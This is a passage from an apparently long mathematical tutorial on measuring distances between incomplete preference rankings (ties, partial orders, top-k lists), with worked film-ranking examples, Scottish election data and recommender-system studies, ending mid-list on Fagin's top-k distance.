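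Under K(1/2), a blank form differs from a random ranking in two ways. A random ranking of five films can be very close to Ana's or very far from it, while Eva's blank form is always at distance 5. Two random rankings are 5 apart on average, but if a sixth friend also hands in a blank form, K(1/2) puts that friend at distance 0 from Eva, as if they agreed completely.

Nishimura and Ok object to the distance that K(1/2) gives between a full ranking and no ranking at all. In their example, swapping the second and last of four ranked alternatives produces three discordant pairs, so the new ranking is at distance 3 from the original. Someone who is undecided about all four alternatives is also at distance 3. Nishimura and Ok find this hard to accept, because the person with the altered ranking still has the same favourite, whereas the undecided person might choose any of the four. Their objection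 is strongest when preferences matter mainly as a guide to choices.

### Ties and refusals to compare

Economists often use the *Kemeny–Snell–Bogart metric*, which also covers people who cannot compare some alternatives. It represents each person's preferences as a set of statements of the form "x is at least as good as y" and counts the statements that only one of the two people accepts. Bogart extended Kemeny and Snell's distance to partial orders, using modified axioms.

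If Ana prefers b to c and Ben prefers c to b, each holds one preference that the other doesn't, so the pair {b, c} adds 2 to the distance. If Ben instead cannot compare b and c, only Ana holds such a preference, and the pair adds 1. On partial orders, the metric is therefore twice K(1/2), with uncompared pairs treated as ties.

A tie also adds 1, because someone who considers b and c equally good accepts both statements, one of which Ana rejects. Mirkin and Fenner (2016), in *Tied rankings, ordered partitions, and weak orders*, prove that for rankings with ties this count equals Kemeny's distance. They call the result counter-intuitive because Kemeny's distance compares tables with three possible entries (1, 0 and −1), while a statement is either in the set or not. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (2026) uses the same values of 0, 1 and 2 to look for a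 group ranking that may contain ties.

A refusal to compare is therefore as far from a clear preference as a tie is. The distance between a tie and a refusal depends on the version of the metric. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) applies the count of statements to preferences that may contain both ties and refusals. A person who reports a tie accepts both statements and a person who refuses to compare accepts neither, so the pair adds 2, as much as opposite preferences do. In a version that Nishimura and Ok describe, each of the two statements in a tie counts only half, so the pair adds 1. If a table has a 0 for both ties and refusals, the pair adds nothing. Anyone whose data contain both kinds of answer has to choose between these versions.

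### Tau-b and gamma

If either person ties a pair, the usual tau can't reach 1 or −1, because that pair counts toward tau's denominator, the total number of pairs, but not toward C, the number of pairs in the same order, or D, the number in opposite orders. *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages* (2023) shows how much ties can lower tau's maximum. It compares six word orders, which make 15 pairs. One of its measures ties two pairs, so its tau with any other measure is at most 13/15. Another only separates one order from the other five, so it ties ten pairs and its tau is at most 1/3.

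*Tau-b* corrects for this by counting only the pairs that people order. If the first person orders P₁ pairs and the second orders P₂, then

tau-b = (C − D) / √(P₁P₂)

As Mirkin and Fenner explain, tau-b is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to the two people's tables of 1, 0 and −1. It equals 1 only if both people order the same pairs in the same way. Ana orders ten pairs and Dan four, so even with no discordant pairs their tau-b is 4/√40, or about 0.63.

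The *Goodman–Kruskal gamma* leaves out every pair that either person ties:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

| Compared with Dan | C | D | K(1/2) | Tau | Tau-b | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Cleo | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 4 | 7 | −0.4 | −0.63 | −1 |

Gamma has the same weakness as a penalty of 0. Dan has a gamma of 1 with Ana, and he would also have a gamma of 1 with someone who ranks the films a e d c b. Yet Ana and that person disagree about six of ten pairs, and their gamma is −0.2. Gamma works well as a narrower measure of how often two people agree when both have a preference. It is safest to report it with the number of pairs used, since a gamma of 1 may be based on a single pair.

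Tau-b and gamma are undefined for Eva because both formulas divide by zero. A third coefficient, tau-x, gives her a value. *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) credits it to Emond and Mason, who based it on Kemeny and Snell's distance. It equals 1 − 4K(1/2)/(n(n − 1)), so Eva scores 0 with Ana, Ben and Cleo, and 1 with anyone else who hands in a blank form.

### Which place does an unranked film get?

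To compute the footrule, we have to assign places to the four films Dan left blank, and there are two common conventions for doing so. Under the *average* convention, each film gets the mean of the remaining places, 2 to 5, which is 3.5. Under the *last-place* convention, which Duchin and Tapp call "pessimistic", each film gets place 5.

Duchin and Tapp compare the ballots (A, B, D, F) and (B, C, A) in an election with six candidates. The first voter leaves out C and E, and the second leaves out D, E and F.

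| Candidate | Places, average convention | Difference | Places, last-place convention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 and 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| C | 5.5 and 2 | 3.5 | 6 and 2 | 4 |
| D | 3 and 5 | 2 | 3 and 6 | 3 |
| E | 5.5 and 5 | 0.5 | 6 and 6 | 0 |
| F | 4 and 5 | 1 | 4 and 6 | 2 |
| Total | | 10 | | 12 |

Duchin and Tapp halve the footrule so that a swap of neighbours counts as 1, which puts the ballots 5 or 6 apart, depending on the convention. The conventions differ even on candidate E, whom neither voter ranks. The average convention gives E a slightly better place on the shorter ballot, because more candidates share the bottom places there.

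The two conventions differ more on blank forms. Under the average convention, Eva's blank form puts every film in place 3, and its footrule distance from any full ranking is 6. Under the last-place convention, it puts every film in place 5, and the distance is 10. The average distance between unrelated rankings is 8, so a blank form is closer than that under the average convention and farther under the last-place convention. Neither version of the footrule shares K(1/2)'s property of putting a blank form exactly at the average distance for unrelated rankings.

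The last-place convention can also put a short list farther from a ranking than that ranking's complete reversal. The reverse of Ben's ranking, a e d c b, has a footrule distance of 12 from his. Dan contradicts Ben on only four pairs and leaves the other six open, yet his distance from Ben is 14. Under the average convention it is 9, which seems more reasonable.

### Small changes to a ballot

Duchin and Tapp nevertheless prefer the last-place convention, for a reason that has to do with how one ballot can turn into another. They draw a network in which every possible ballot is a point, and lines connect ballots that differ by one small change. There are two kinds of change:

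- Swapping two neighbours on the ballot has length 1.
- Adding a name at the end, or deleting the last name, has a length of half the number of candidates who are missing from the longer of the two ballots.

The second length follows from counting a tie as 1/2. When Dan adds film b to his list, he breaks its ties with c, d and e, so this step has length 1.5. Adding c has length 1 and adding d has length 0.5. Film e is then last by default. The total is 3, which is his K(1/2) from Ana. Duchin and Tapp prove that the shortest route through the network always equals K(1/2).

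If a pair that is tied in one ballot and ranked in the other counts as 1/2, passing through a nearly blank ballot doesn't shorten the route between two complete ballots. Reversing the ballot A B C D takes six swaps of neighbours. Another route is to delete every name but A, add D below it, swap the two, delete A, and then add C, B and A in that order. Both routes have length 6. If such a pair counted as less than 1/2, the second route would be shorter and the triangle inequality would fail.

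To get the footrule, Duchin and Tapp add shortcuts that swap any two names on a ballot. A shortcut's length is the difference between the two names' positions, so swapping first and fourth place has length 3. The shortest route between two ballots is then exactly half their footrule distance, but only under the last-place convention.

The difference comes from the films that stay blank. Suppose Dan changes his one-film list from a to b in small steps. He adds b below a, swaps the two, then deletes a. Under the last-place convention, the steps have lengths 1.5, 1 and 1.5 by the halved footrule, and their total of 4 equals the direct distance. Under the average convention, the steps have the same lengths, but the direct distance is only 2.5. Adding b pushes c, d and e down from place 3.5 to place 4, and deleting a moves them back up, which adds to the total for the steps but not to the direct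 distance. To remove the discrepancy, the network would need a direct line from a to b, and many more lines between other ballots that differ by more than one small change.

This is a good reason to place unranked alternatives last when studying ballots as a network. It is less persuasive as a claim about voters, since there is no evidence that people revise their ballots one small step at a time.

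The convention also works less well once ties may occur anywhere in a ranking. For ballots with blanks only at the end, the inequality K ≤ F ≤ 2K still holds, with K(1/2) as K and the last-place footrule as F. But Duchin and Tapp give an example with larger tied groups where it fails. One voter ties ten candidates and X at the top, and ties B and Y at the bottom. The other voter swaps X and Y. Their K(1/2) is 12, while the last-place footrule is only 4. Adding candidates to the top group increases K(1/2) but leaves the footrule at 4. Fagin and his co-authors proved that the inequality holds for all rankings with ties under the average convention.

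### More than 1,000 Scottish elections

Real ballots can show whether the choice of distance matters. Duchin and Tapp examined 1,070 local elections in Scotland, from the regular council elections of 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022. Voters rank as many candidates as they like. The elections had between 3 and 14 candidates, most often seven, and almost all filled three or four seats.

The 2017 election in the Edinburgh ward of Pentland Hills shows how incomplete ranked ballots can be. Seven candidates stood and 11,315 people voted. The average ballot ranked 3.2 candidates, 967 voters ranked only one, and 1,431 ranked all seven. The most common ballot, with 1,342 votes, ranked only the two Conservatives, in alphabetical order. Some of these voters may have been indifferent between the two and followed the order of names on the ballot paper, in which case their ballots record a strict preference where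 there was a tie.

Duchin and Tapp looked for the two ballots that best represent the electorate, meaning the pair that minimizes the total distance from each voter to the nearer of the two. In Pentland Hills, one was always the ballot with the two Conservatives. The other always began with the two Scottish National Party (SNP) candidates, whichever distance and convention they used, though the names that followed varied. With three representative ballots, every distance gave the same three.

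The Kendall distance and the footrule picked the same single most representative ballot in 74.6% of the 1,070 elections, and the same pair of ballots in 73.5%. They agreed more closely on how to group voters. When Duchin and Tapp divided each electorate into two groups, changing only the distance moved 2% to 4% of ballots to the other group on average, depending on the grouping method, while changing the method moved about 7%. The average and last-place conventions gave very similar results.

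Part of the agreement is a mathematical necessity. Duchin and Tapp prove that two distances within a factor of two of each other must divide a sufficiently polarized electorate in the same way. For one method, an electorate is polarized enough if every ballot is within some distance r of one of two centres and the centres are more than 10r apart. But with seven candidates no two ballots are more than 21 apart, so every ballot would have to be within about two swaps of a centre. Pentland Hills, where voters cast 1,238 different ballots, is far from meeting this condition. The agreement there comes from how these Scottish voters ranked the candidates, and other electorates might behave differently.

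The researchers also grouped the candidates, treating two as similar if voters tend to place them close together. The grouping did not use party labels, so the labels could serve as a check. In 855 elections, at least one of the five major parties had more than one candidate. Dividing the candidates into two groups separated members of the same party in only eight elections with one method and three with another. Across the data, the SNP and the Greens were the closest parties.

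Under the last-place convention, two candidates whom a voter leaves unranked both get last place, so the difference between them on that ballot is zero. Candidates whom few voters rank therefore look alike, even if they have nothing else in common. One method avoids this by averaging over all the ways voters could have completed their ballots.

### When indecision should cost something

In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) use a rank distance that allows ties to choose between voting rules. They divide the voters at random into two groups, apply each rule to both groups, and choose the rule whose two results are closest on average. A rule that gives very different results for two random halves of the same electorate depends too much on who happened to vote.

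Without a penalty for ties, a useless rule that always declares all candidates equal would win, because it gives the same result for both groups and so has a distance of 0. Berker and colleagues therefore penalize ties by 1/2, a weight inspired by tau-b.

K(1/2) would not have solved Berker and colleagues' problem, because it adds nothing to the distance when both results tie the same pair. They instead add 1/2 for every pair that is tied in at least one of the two results. The useless rule that ties all alternatives then scores n(n − 1)/4, which is as bad as the average score of a rule that picks rankings at random. The measure is no longer a metric, because a result with ties has a positive distance from itself, but this does little harm when scoring voting rules.

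*Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring Their Alignment* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) uses the distance to measure how well a language model's choices match a user's preferences. The intended use is a car's voice assistant that reminds the driver to bring useful objects. On a rainy day, a user might be indifferent between a raincoat and an umbrella, prefer both to a jacket, and prefer the jacket to a laptop or keys, which are equally useless. One assistant ties the raincoat and umbrella at the top and ties the other three objects below them. Another ranks all five in the order raincoat, umbrella, jacket, laptop, keys.

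Both assistants are at distance 2p from the user. The first misses that the user prefers the jacket to the laptop and to the keys, while the second adds two preferences that the user doesn't have. The distance can't distinguish these errors for any value of p, because a pair tied in only one ranking adds p whichever ranking has the tie. Karnysheva and colleagues therefore also report the share of the user's strict preferences that the assistant respects, which is 75% for the first assistant and 100% for the second.

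The two measures led to opposite conclusions in an experiment on three language models from 2023 (GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2). The experiment used 40 objects in 23 situations and compared the language models' answers with the preferences of a model user who sorted the objects into three or four groups on average. The language models compared the objects two at a time, and their answers were often inconsistent. One method of turning these answers into a ranking gave each object a point for every win and half a point for every tie. Another method treated objects as tied if their comparisons formed a cycle.

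The points method preserved 68% to 85% of the user's strict preferences, depending on the model, while the cycle method preserved only 1% to 14%. But the cycle method did better by K(1/2), with average distances of 167 to 177, compared with 242 to 254 for the points method. The cycle method had tied almost everything, and with Llama 2 it put all 40 objects in a single group in nearly every situation.

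A distance that adds 1/2 when only one of two orders ties a pair can favor an assistant that ties everything over one that gives a detailed ranking. Tying everything adds 1/2 for each pair the user orders, but nothing for the many pairs the user ties. A detailed ranking adds 1/2 for each pair the user ties and 1 for each pair it orders the opposite way.

Karnysheva and colleagues report that reversing all of the user's preferences would give an average distance of 568. Tying everything should then give half of that, 284, but Llama 2, which tied nearly everything, scored 177, so the exact scores should be treated with some caution.

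## What if a person's preferences form only a partial order?

Finn says he prefers film a to film b but says nothing about film c. Gita ranks all three films in the order a, c, b. How far apart are their preferences?

Dan put film a first and left the other four places blank, which could be treated as a tie, but Finn's silence about c can't be. His statement fits three full rankings (a b c, a c b and c a b), which are the completions of his partial order. Their Kendall distances from Gita's ranking are 1, 0 and 1. Measuring Finn's distance from Gita therefore means comparing a set of rankings with a single ranking, or with another set if Gita leaves gaps too.

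### Four distances between sets of rankings

- The *smallest distance*, or nearest-neighbour distance, is the Kendall distance between the two completions that are closest to each other, one from each person. It measures how much disagreement the two people's statements force on them.
- The *largest distance* uses the two completions that are farthest apart. It measures how much the two people could disagree.
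- The *average distance* is the mean over all pairs of completions, one from each person. It is the distance to expect if every completion is equally likely to be the person's true ranking.
- The *Hausdorff distance* assumes that one person fills in their gaps in the most awkward way and the other then fills in theirs to match as closely as possible. It measures how far apart they would still be, taking whichever order of play gives the larger result.

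The Hausdorff distance is the larger of maxₓ minᵧ K(x, y) and maxᵧ minₓ K(x, y), where x ranges over one person's completions and y over the other's.

| Finn (a over b) compared with | Smallest | Average | Largest | Hausdorff | K(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita, who ranks a c b | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| someone who ranks b c a | 2 | 2.33 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| someone who also says only "a over b" | 0 | 0.89 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
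| someone who says only "b over a" | 1 | 2.11 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The last column adds half a point for each pair that only one person has ranked. When one person has a full ranking, the Hausdorff distance equals the largest distance, because that person has no gaps to fill. The two distances differ when both people leave gaps. Two people who both say only "a over b" have the same three completions, so their Hausdorff distance is 0.

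Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011) point out in *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* that the Hausdorff distance is a metric. The smallest distance isn't, because it puts a blank form at distance 0 from everyone, as a penalty of 0 for ties does. The smallest distance suits people who will accept any order of the alternatives they haven't compared, which is how Brandenburg and colleagues describe their voters.

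The average distance obeys the triangle inequality, but a partial order with gaps is at a positive distance from itself. Ha and Haddawy (2003) consider this an advantage in *Similarity of personal preferences*. They argue that if we know nothing about two people's tastes, we wouldn't want to call those tastes the same. This is a good reason to use the average distance to find people with similar tastes, but it is a poor choice for checking whether two people gave the same answers.

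### Why unsettled pairs are not coin tosses

The average distance between Finn and Gita is 2/3, while the half-point charge gives 1. We can calculate the average one pair of films at a time. If x is above y in a share p of one person's completions and a share q of the other's, then a random completion from each will order the pair differently with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The average distance is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs.

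Two of Finn's three completions put a above c, and two put c above b. Gita ranks both pairs the same way, so each pair adds 1/3. The half-point charge treats either order as equally likely for both pairs, but Finn's one statement carries some information about them. Since he puts a above b, a is likely to be fairly high on his list and b fairly low.

The effect grows as a person says more. Suppose Finn ranks nine films with a at the top and still doesn't mention c. Film c could go in ten places, and a is above it in nine of them.

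Ties, by contrast, do act like coin tosses, so the average equals K(1/2) when one person ranks with ties and the other without.

### Sampling completions

Ha and Haddawy divide the average by the number of pairs and call the result the *probabilistic distance*. It is the probability that two people order a randomly chosen pair differently when each person's completion is drawn at random. For Finn and Gita it is 2/9.

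Computing it exactly is rarely practical. If someone states no preferences among ten films, their partial order has 3,628,800 completions. The formula with p and q avoids comparing every pair of completions, but finding p still requires counting the completions that rank x above y. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting the completions of a partial order is #P-complete, so a fast method for counting them would also solve every NP-complete problem quickly.

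Ha and Haddawy therefore estimate the distance from a random sample. They use a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state, which Russ Bubley and Martin Dyer designed for drawing completions. It starts from any completion and repeats these steps:

1. Toss a coin. On heads, leave the ranking as it is.
2. On tails, choose two neighbouring places at random, with those near the middle of the list more likely.
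3. Swap the two films there if the new ranking still respects every stated preference. Otherwise, leave the ranking as it is.

From a b c, Finn's chain can move to a c b and from there to c a b, but it never puts b above a. Each move is as likely as its reverse, so in the long run the chain visits every completion equally often. Bubley and Dyer showed that about n³ log n steps are enough to get close to this uniform distribution. An estimate of Finn's distance from Gita based on 50 independently drawn completions would typically be off by about 0.07, and halving that error would take 200 completions.

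Ha and Haddawy suggest a simpler kind of average, which takes each film's average place over a person's completions and then applies the footrule to these averages. For Finn, a has an average place of 4/3, c of 2 and b of 8/3, so the footrule distance from Gita's places 1, 2 and 3 is 2/3. Identical partial orders are now at distance 0. Ha and Haddawy call the result a metric, but different partial orders can be at distance 0 too. For example, someone who says "a over b" and "c over d" has the same average places as someone who says "a over d" and "c over b". The average places are #P-complete to compute, so they have to be estimated by sampling as well.

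### A film recommender

In their MovieFinder trial, Ha and Haddawy recorded ten graduate students' complete preferences over 50 films. They then simulated questioning one of the students again and measured the probabilistic distance from the growing partial order to all ten stored preferences. At first all ten were equally far away. As the answers came in, the set of closest matches shrank towards the student's own preferences. This is reassuring, but the test was fairly easy because the student's own preferences were among the ten.

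*The Decision-Theoretic Interactive Video Advisor* (Nguyen and Haddawy, 2013) describes a fuller system, DIVA. A new user lists some films they liked, some they disliked and some they found average. DIVA assumes the user prefers every liked film to every average one, and every average film to every disliked one. This gives a partial order in which films on the same list are not compared with each other, and unlisted films are not compared with any other film.

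DIVA then samples completions of the new user's partial order and finds the stored user at the smallest average distance. It keeps the sampled completion closest to that stored user and recommends the films at the top. The stored user's tastes fill the gaps in the new user's preferences without overriding any the new user has stated.

The stored preferences came from 500 users of EachMovie, an earlier recommender, who had rated an average of about 70 films. Nguyen and Haddawy removed ten of these users and hid all but three of the films each had liked. They compared DIVA with the method of GroupLens, a recommender that measures the similarity between two users by the ordinary correlation of their numerical ratings.

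| | Recommended films that the user liked | Hidden liked films that the system found |
|---|---|---|
| DIVA, best settings | 86% | 40% |
| GroupLens method | 65% | 35% |

DIVA did better on both counts, but this is weak evidence for the probabilistic distance because the test had only ten users and the two systems differ in more than their similarity measures. DIVA uses pairwise preferences and follows a single stored user, whereas GroupLens uses numerical ratings and combines those of many users.

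The samples were also probably far from uniform. Nguyen and Haddawy compared the top 100 films and ran the chain for 50 to 150 iterations per completion, but the guarantee requires roughly a million steps for 100 films. If an iteration is one step of the chain, as their description suggests, each sampled completion was close to the one before it. Longer runs and larger samples raised the share of liked films among the recommendations only from 80% to 86%, so the recommender may not need accurate distances.

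### Are all completions equally likely?

The average distance depends on the assumption that every completion is equally likely. Ha and Haddawy defend this assumption as a way to assume as little as possible. They prefer to use any further knowledge about a person to rule out some completions instead of giving the remaining ones different probabilities.

For Finn, the assumption is exactly right under two conditions. All six rankings of the three films must have been equally likely before he spoke, and whoever asked him about a and b must have chosen that pair without any hint of his preferences. Changing either condition changes the answer:

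- If Finn was naming his favourite and least favourite films, his ranking is a c b and his distance from Gita is 0.
- If he was naming his top two, his ranking is a b c and the distance is 1.
- If c is a hit that 80% of people who prefer a to b put first, and the other two completions are equally common, the average rises from 0.67 to 0.9.

How a person came to state a preference can therefore matter more than which orders the preference rules out. Ha and Haddawy acknowledge part of this problem. They note that people are more likely to have seen films they expected to like, and so more likely to express preferences about them, but they leave open how a distance should allow for this. So films that a person doesn't mention may belong lower in that person's list, on average, than random placement would put them.

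It is also unclear which completions to count. If Finn may be indifferent between two films, his statement also fits "a and c tied, then b" and "a, then b and c tied". Ha and Haddawy's definition allows such ties and counts a full conflict when one order ties two films and the other ranks them. With five equally likely completions, Finn's average distance from Gita is 0.8, so allowing ties changes the result by a fifth.

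Some people's statements have no completion. If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, no ranking fits all three preferences. Ha and Haddawy met this problem when they extended their distance to preferences between gambles. They used a psychology experiment in which students considered gambles that gave even chances of living for either of two numbers of years, and named the certain number of years they found equally good. A completion here is a utility function that assigns a value to each length of life and fits all of a student's answers. Only 3 of 38 students had one.

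For the others, Ha and Haddawy added answers in random order for as long as some utility function still fitted them. They then compared the distance with a simple score for attitude to risk, and found that the two agreed on which of two students was closer to a third in 72% to 80% of cases. Ha and Haddawy say a random distance would agree with the score about 33% of the time, but picking one of the two students at random would agree half of the time, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

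### Which distances are hard to compute?

Finding the smallest distance looks easier than finding the average, since it takes only one good completion. A natural method is to fill in every pair Finn hasn't settled with Gita's preference. He already agrees with her that a beats b, so this gives him the order a c b and a distance of 0.

The method fails when the other person ranks b c a. Finn would borrow "b over c" and "c over a", but these form a cycle with his own "a over b". He has to drop one of the borrowed preferences, so the smallest distance is 2, although he contradicts the other person about only one pair. With many films there may be many overlapping cycles, and finding the smallest distance means breaking them all by dropping as few borrowed preferences as possible.

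Brandenburg and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, even when only one of the two people has left gaps. Finding the largest distance is just as hard, because any ranking's distance from Gita's ranking and its distance from the reverse of Gita's add up to the total number of pairs. The largest distance from Gita is therefore the number of pairs minus the smallest distance from her reverse. For Finn this is 3 − 2 = 1. The largest distance from a full ranking is also the Hausdorff distance, so the Hausdorff distance is hard to compute too. Deciding whether it stays within a given limit is coNP-complete, because one distant completion is enough to prove that it exceeds the limit, but there may be no short proof that it doesn't.

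The difficulty does not arise with ties. If one person ties b and c, the other's preference can break the tie without affecting any film outside the tied group, so no circles arise. The smallest distance is then the number of pairs that the two people order in opposite ways. To find the Hausdorff distance, one breaks the first person's ties against the second's preferences, then breaks the second's ties in line with the first's, and counts the pairs ordered in opposite ways. One then repeats this with the roles exchanged and takes the larger count. Merge sort can count these pairs in about n log n steps. The smallest distance between Dan and Ana is 0, and the Hausdorff distance is 6.

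| | Two rankings with ties | A full ranking and a partial order |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest Kendall distance | about n log n steps | NP-complete, but a fast method comes within a factor of 2 |
| Hausdorff Kendall distance | about n log n steps | coNP-complete |
| Smallest footrule distance | about n steps | NP-complete, but a fast method comes within a factor of 6 |

The fast method for the Kendall distance first solves an easier problem, in which a pair may be, say, 70% in one order and 30% in the other. Rounding these shares gives one order for every pair, though some circles may remain. The method then picks a film, puts the films that beat it above and the rest below, and repeats this within each part. If the film is chosen carefully, the resulting distance is at most twice the smallest one. A similar method by other researchers, for a more general problem, guarantees only a factor of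 3. The factor is 2 here because the borrowed preferences all come from a single ranking, so they can't form a circle by themselves.

The footrule results come from a companion report, *The Nearest Neighbor Spearman Footrule Distance for Bucket, Interval, and Partial Orders* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011). It shows that the smallest distances also satisfy K ≤ F ≤ 2K. The factor of 6 is twice the older factor of 3, so replacing 3 with the improved factor of 2 lowers the 6 to 4.

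That report also identifies a middle case, the *interval order*, in which each alternative has a range, such as "between 6 and 8 out of 10". A person prefers one alternative to another only if its range lies entirely above the other's. Finn's preferences fit this pattern if the range for c overlaps those for a and b. Finding the smallest footrule distance between an interval order and a full ranking takes about n steps. The method fills the places from the top, and at each place it considers only films with no better film left to place. If the other person ranks one of these films at the current place or higher, that film goes next. Otherwise, the method picks the film whose range has the highest minimum.

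Not every partial order can be represented by giving each option a range and ranking one option above another when its range ends before the other's begins. Suppose someone states only that they prefer a to b and c to d. If a's range ends no later than c's, then a must also rank above d. Otherwise, c must rank above b. Either way, the ranges add a preference the person never stated. Such patterns are common when preferences are conditional, as when someone prefers white wine only if the meal is fish.

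Missing comparisons also make a group's ranking harder to find. Even with two voters, minimizing the sum of the smallest Kendall distances to the voters' preferences is NP-complete if one voter gives only a partial order. The footrule loses its computational advantage once voters may tie alternatives, because minimizing the sum of its smallest distances is then NP-complete.

### A way round enumeration

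Dezert and colleagues begin by comparing every possible completion of the two partial orders. In their example, one person says only "C over A" and another says only "A over B". Three objects have 13 possible orders if ties are allowed, and five of them fit each statement, which gives 25 pairs of completions. Across these pairs, the Frobenius distance, the square-root version of Kemeny's distance, ranges from 0 to the maximum of 1 and averages 0.70.

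Dezert and colleagues conclude that the two people are more dissimilar than similar, because 0.70 is above 0.5. A fairer benchmark is 0.56, the average that the same method gives for two people who state no preferences. The result is still higher, and the Kendall distance without ties supports the same conclusion, averaging 59% of its maximum against 50% for unrelated rankings. The two people compared different pairs, so they haven't contradicted each other, but the first statement suggests that A is low on one list, and the second suggests that A is high on the other.

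Brute force soon becomes impractical, since ten objects have more than 100 million orders with ties. Dezert and colleagues therefore use *belief functions*, which can represent ignorance without assigning probabilities. For each pair of objects, either the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. A total belief of 1 is divided among sets of these three possibilities. All of it goes to one possibility if the person stated a preference, and to the set of all three if the comparison is missing. Assigning belief to the whole set is different from giving each possibility a third.

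The favoured method represents each person's preferences as a table that lists, for every pair of objects, the belief in each of the eight possible sets (including the empty one). The distance between two people is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their tables. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of objects, regardless of the number of completions. The tables can also represent intermediate cases, such as a belief of 0.5 that x is better than y with the rest undecided.

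This method is fast, but a pair that only one person has settled adds as much to the distance as a contradiction. A stated preference and a missing comparison differ in two of the eight entries, by 1 each, and so do two opposite preferences. The example with "C over A" and "A over B" has two pairs that only one person has settled, so the Frobenius distance is 0.82, the same as between two full rankings that contradict each other on two of three pairs. The brute-force average was 0.70.

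The contrast is sharper for Finn and Gita. The method puts Finn and someone who ranks c b a at the same distance from Gita, although Finn agrees with her on the only pair he mentioned. Because the method treats each pair separately, it also can't use the information that "a over b" gives about c. It quickly compares what two people have said, but it isn't a good approximation to the average over completions. Sampling is slower but does approximate that average.

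### One number or an interval?

Ha and Haddawy also propose reporting the interval from the smallest to the largest distance. Unlike the average, the interval doesn't depend on how likely each completion is. The distances under the three stories about how Finn came to mention a and b ranged from 0 to 1, and the interval covers them all.

Intervals are often too wide to be useful. For "C over A" and "A over B", the interval covers every possible distance, so it doesn't show the slight disagreement that the average does. Endpoints are also hard to estimate by sampling. If someone leaves ten films unranked, only one completion in 3.6 million may reach the smallest distance, so an interval estimated from a sample will almost always be too narrow.

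Ha and Haddawy suggest three rules for comparing people by their intervals. Under the cautious rule, one person is closer than another only if their largest distance is below the other's smallest. The optimistic rule compares the smallest distances, and the pessimistic rule compares the largest. Dan's case is an example of what the cautious rule can miss. If his four blank places mean that he hasn't said how he ranks those films, his order has 24 completions.

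| Dan compared with | Smallest | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (a b c d e) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Cleo (b a d c e) | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben (b c d e a) | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Ana is closer to Dan than Ben is in every completion of Dan's preferences, but the cautious rule can't establish this because the intervals for Ana and Ben overlap. Ana and Ben rank b, c, d and e in the same order, so however Dan ranks those films, he disagrees with both about them equally often. He also disagrees with Ben, but not with Ana, about the four pairs that contain film a, so Ben is always exactly 4 farther away. The intervals overlap only because Dan can have one ranking when he is compared with Ana and a different one when he is compared with Ben.

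It is better to compare the two distances within each completion and report how often each person is closer. Dan is closer to Ana than to Cleo in the 12 completions that put c above d, and equally close to both in the other 12. This is easy with sampling, because each sampled completion of Dan's list can be compared with everyone else's. For a single pair of people, it is best to report both the average and the interval, since the average alone doesn't show how much it depends on guesses about the missing comparisons.

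If Dan can't compare the four films, neither the average nor a count of completions describes his preferences. But he is still closer to Ana than to Ben, because that is true for every completion.

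## What if the two people have ranked different alternatives?

Some people so far have left gaps in their preferences, but they have all faced the same films. Three more friends have each ranked three films of their own choosing, favourite first:

- Hugo: a b c
- Iris: a c d
- Jon: b a d

The classical measures can't compare these lists. The Kendall distance depends on how both people order each pair, and Iris hasn't ranked film b. The footrule uses each film's position in both lists, so it has the same problem. For the Ulam distance, taking films out of Hugo's list and reinserting them can't produce Iris's list, because film d isn't on Hugo's.

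The distance between two such lists depends on why films are missing. Hugo may have seen d and left it out because he likes a, b and c better. His list is then a *top-k list*, a ranking of his k favorite films with k = 3, and it implies that he ranks d below c. Or he may never have seen d, in which case his list implies nothing about where he would rank it. Often the list alone doesn't show which is true. For example, a page missing from a search engine's first ten results may be in eleventh place, or the engine may never have indexed it.

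### Comparing only the shared films

The simplest remedy is to delete every film that only one of the two people ranked and compute the Kendall distance between the shortened rankings. Hugo and Iris both ranked a and c, and both prefer a, so their distance is 0. Iris and Jon both ranked a and d, and both prefer a, so their distance is also 0. Hugo and Jon both ranked a and b but in opposite orders, so their distance is 1, the maximum for a single pair.

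The route from Hugo to Jon through Iris therefore has length 0, while the direct distance is 1. This violates the triangle inequality, and the distance isn't even a near metric, since no multiple of 0 reaches 1. This happens because each comparison uses different films. Iris agrees with Hugo about one pair and with Jon about another, but she has no opinion on the pair Hugo and Jon disagree about.

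The remedy also discards a lot of information. If each person ranks ten films picked at random from 100, about 74% of pairs of people share at most one film. These pairs would all be at distance 0, like people with identical tastes. If two people share two films, the distance depends only on which of the two each person prefers, and two strangers would agree on that half of the time.

A distance of zero is less misleading when reported with a measure of overlap. *Assessing the Reliability of Longitudinal Bibliometric Rankings under Incomplete Citation Histories* (2026) ranks publications under several scenarios, and a publication may be eligible in one but not in another. It computes rank correlations only on the shared publications and reports how many there are. For the top 10, 20 and 50, it also reports the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number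 on at least one. For any two of Hugo, Iris and Jon, the Jaccard overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

### When a missing film ranks below the list

Fagin and colleagues developed distances for top-k lists, on which every listed item ranks above every unlisted one. Their version of the Kendall distance covers all the films that appear on at least one of the two lists, and each pair of films falls into one of four cases:

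1. *Both films are on both lists.* The pair counts 0 if the two people order it the same way and 1 if they don't.
2. *Both films are on one list, and only one of them is on the other.* The second person implicitly prefers the film they listed. The pair counts 0 if the first person prefers it too, and 1 otherwise.
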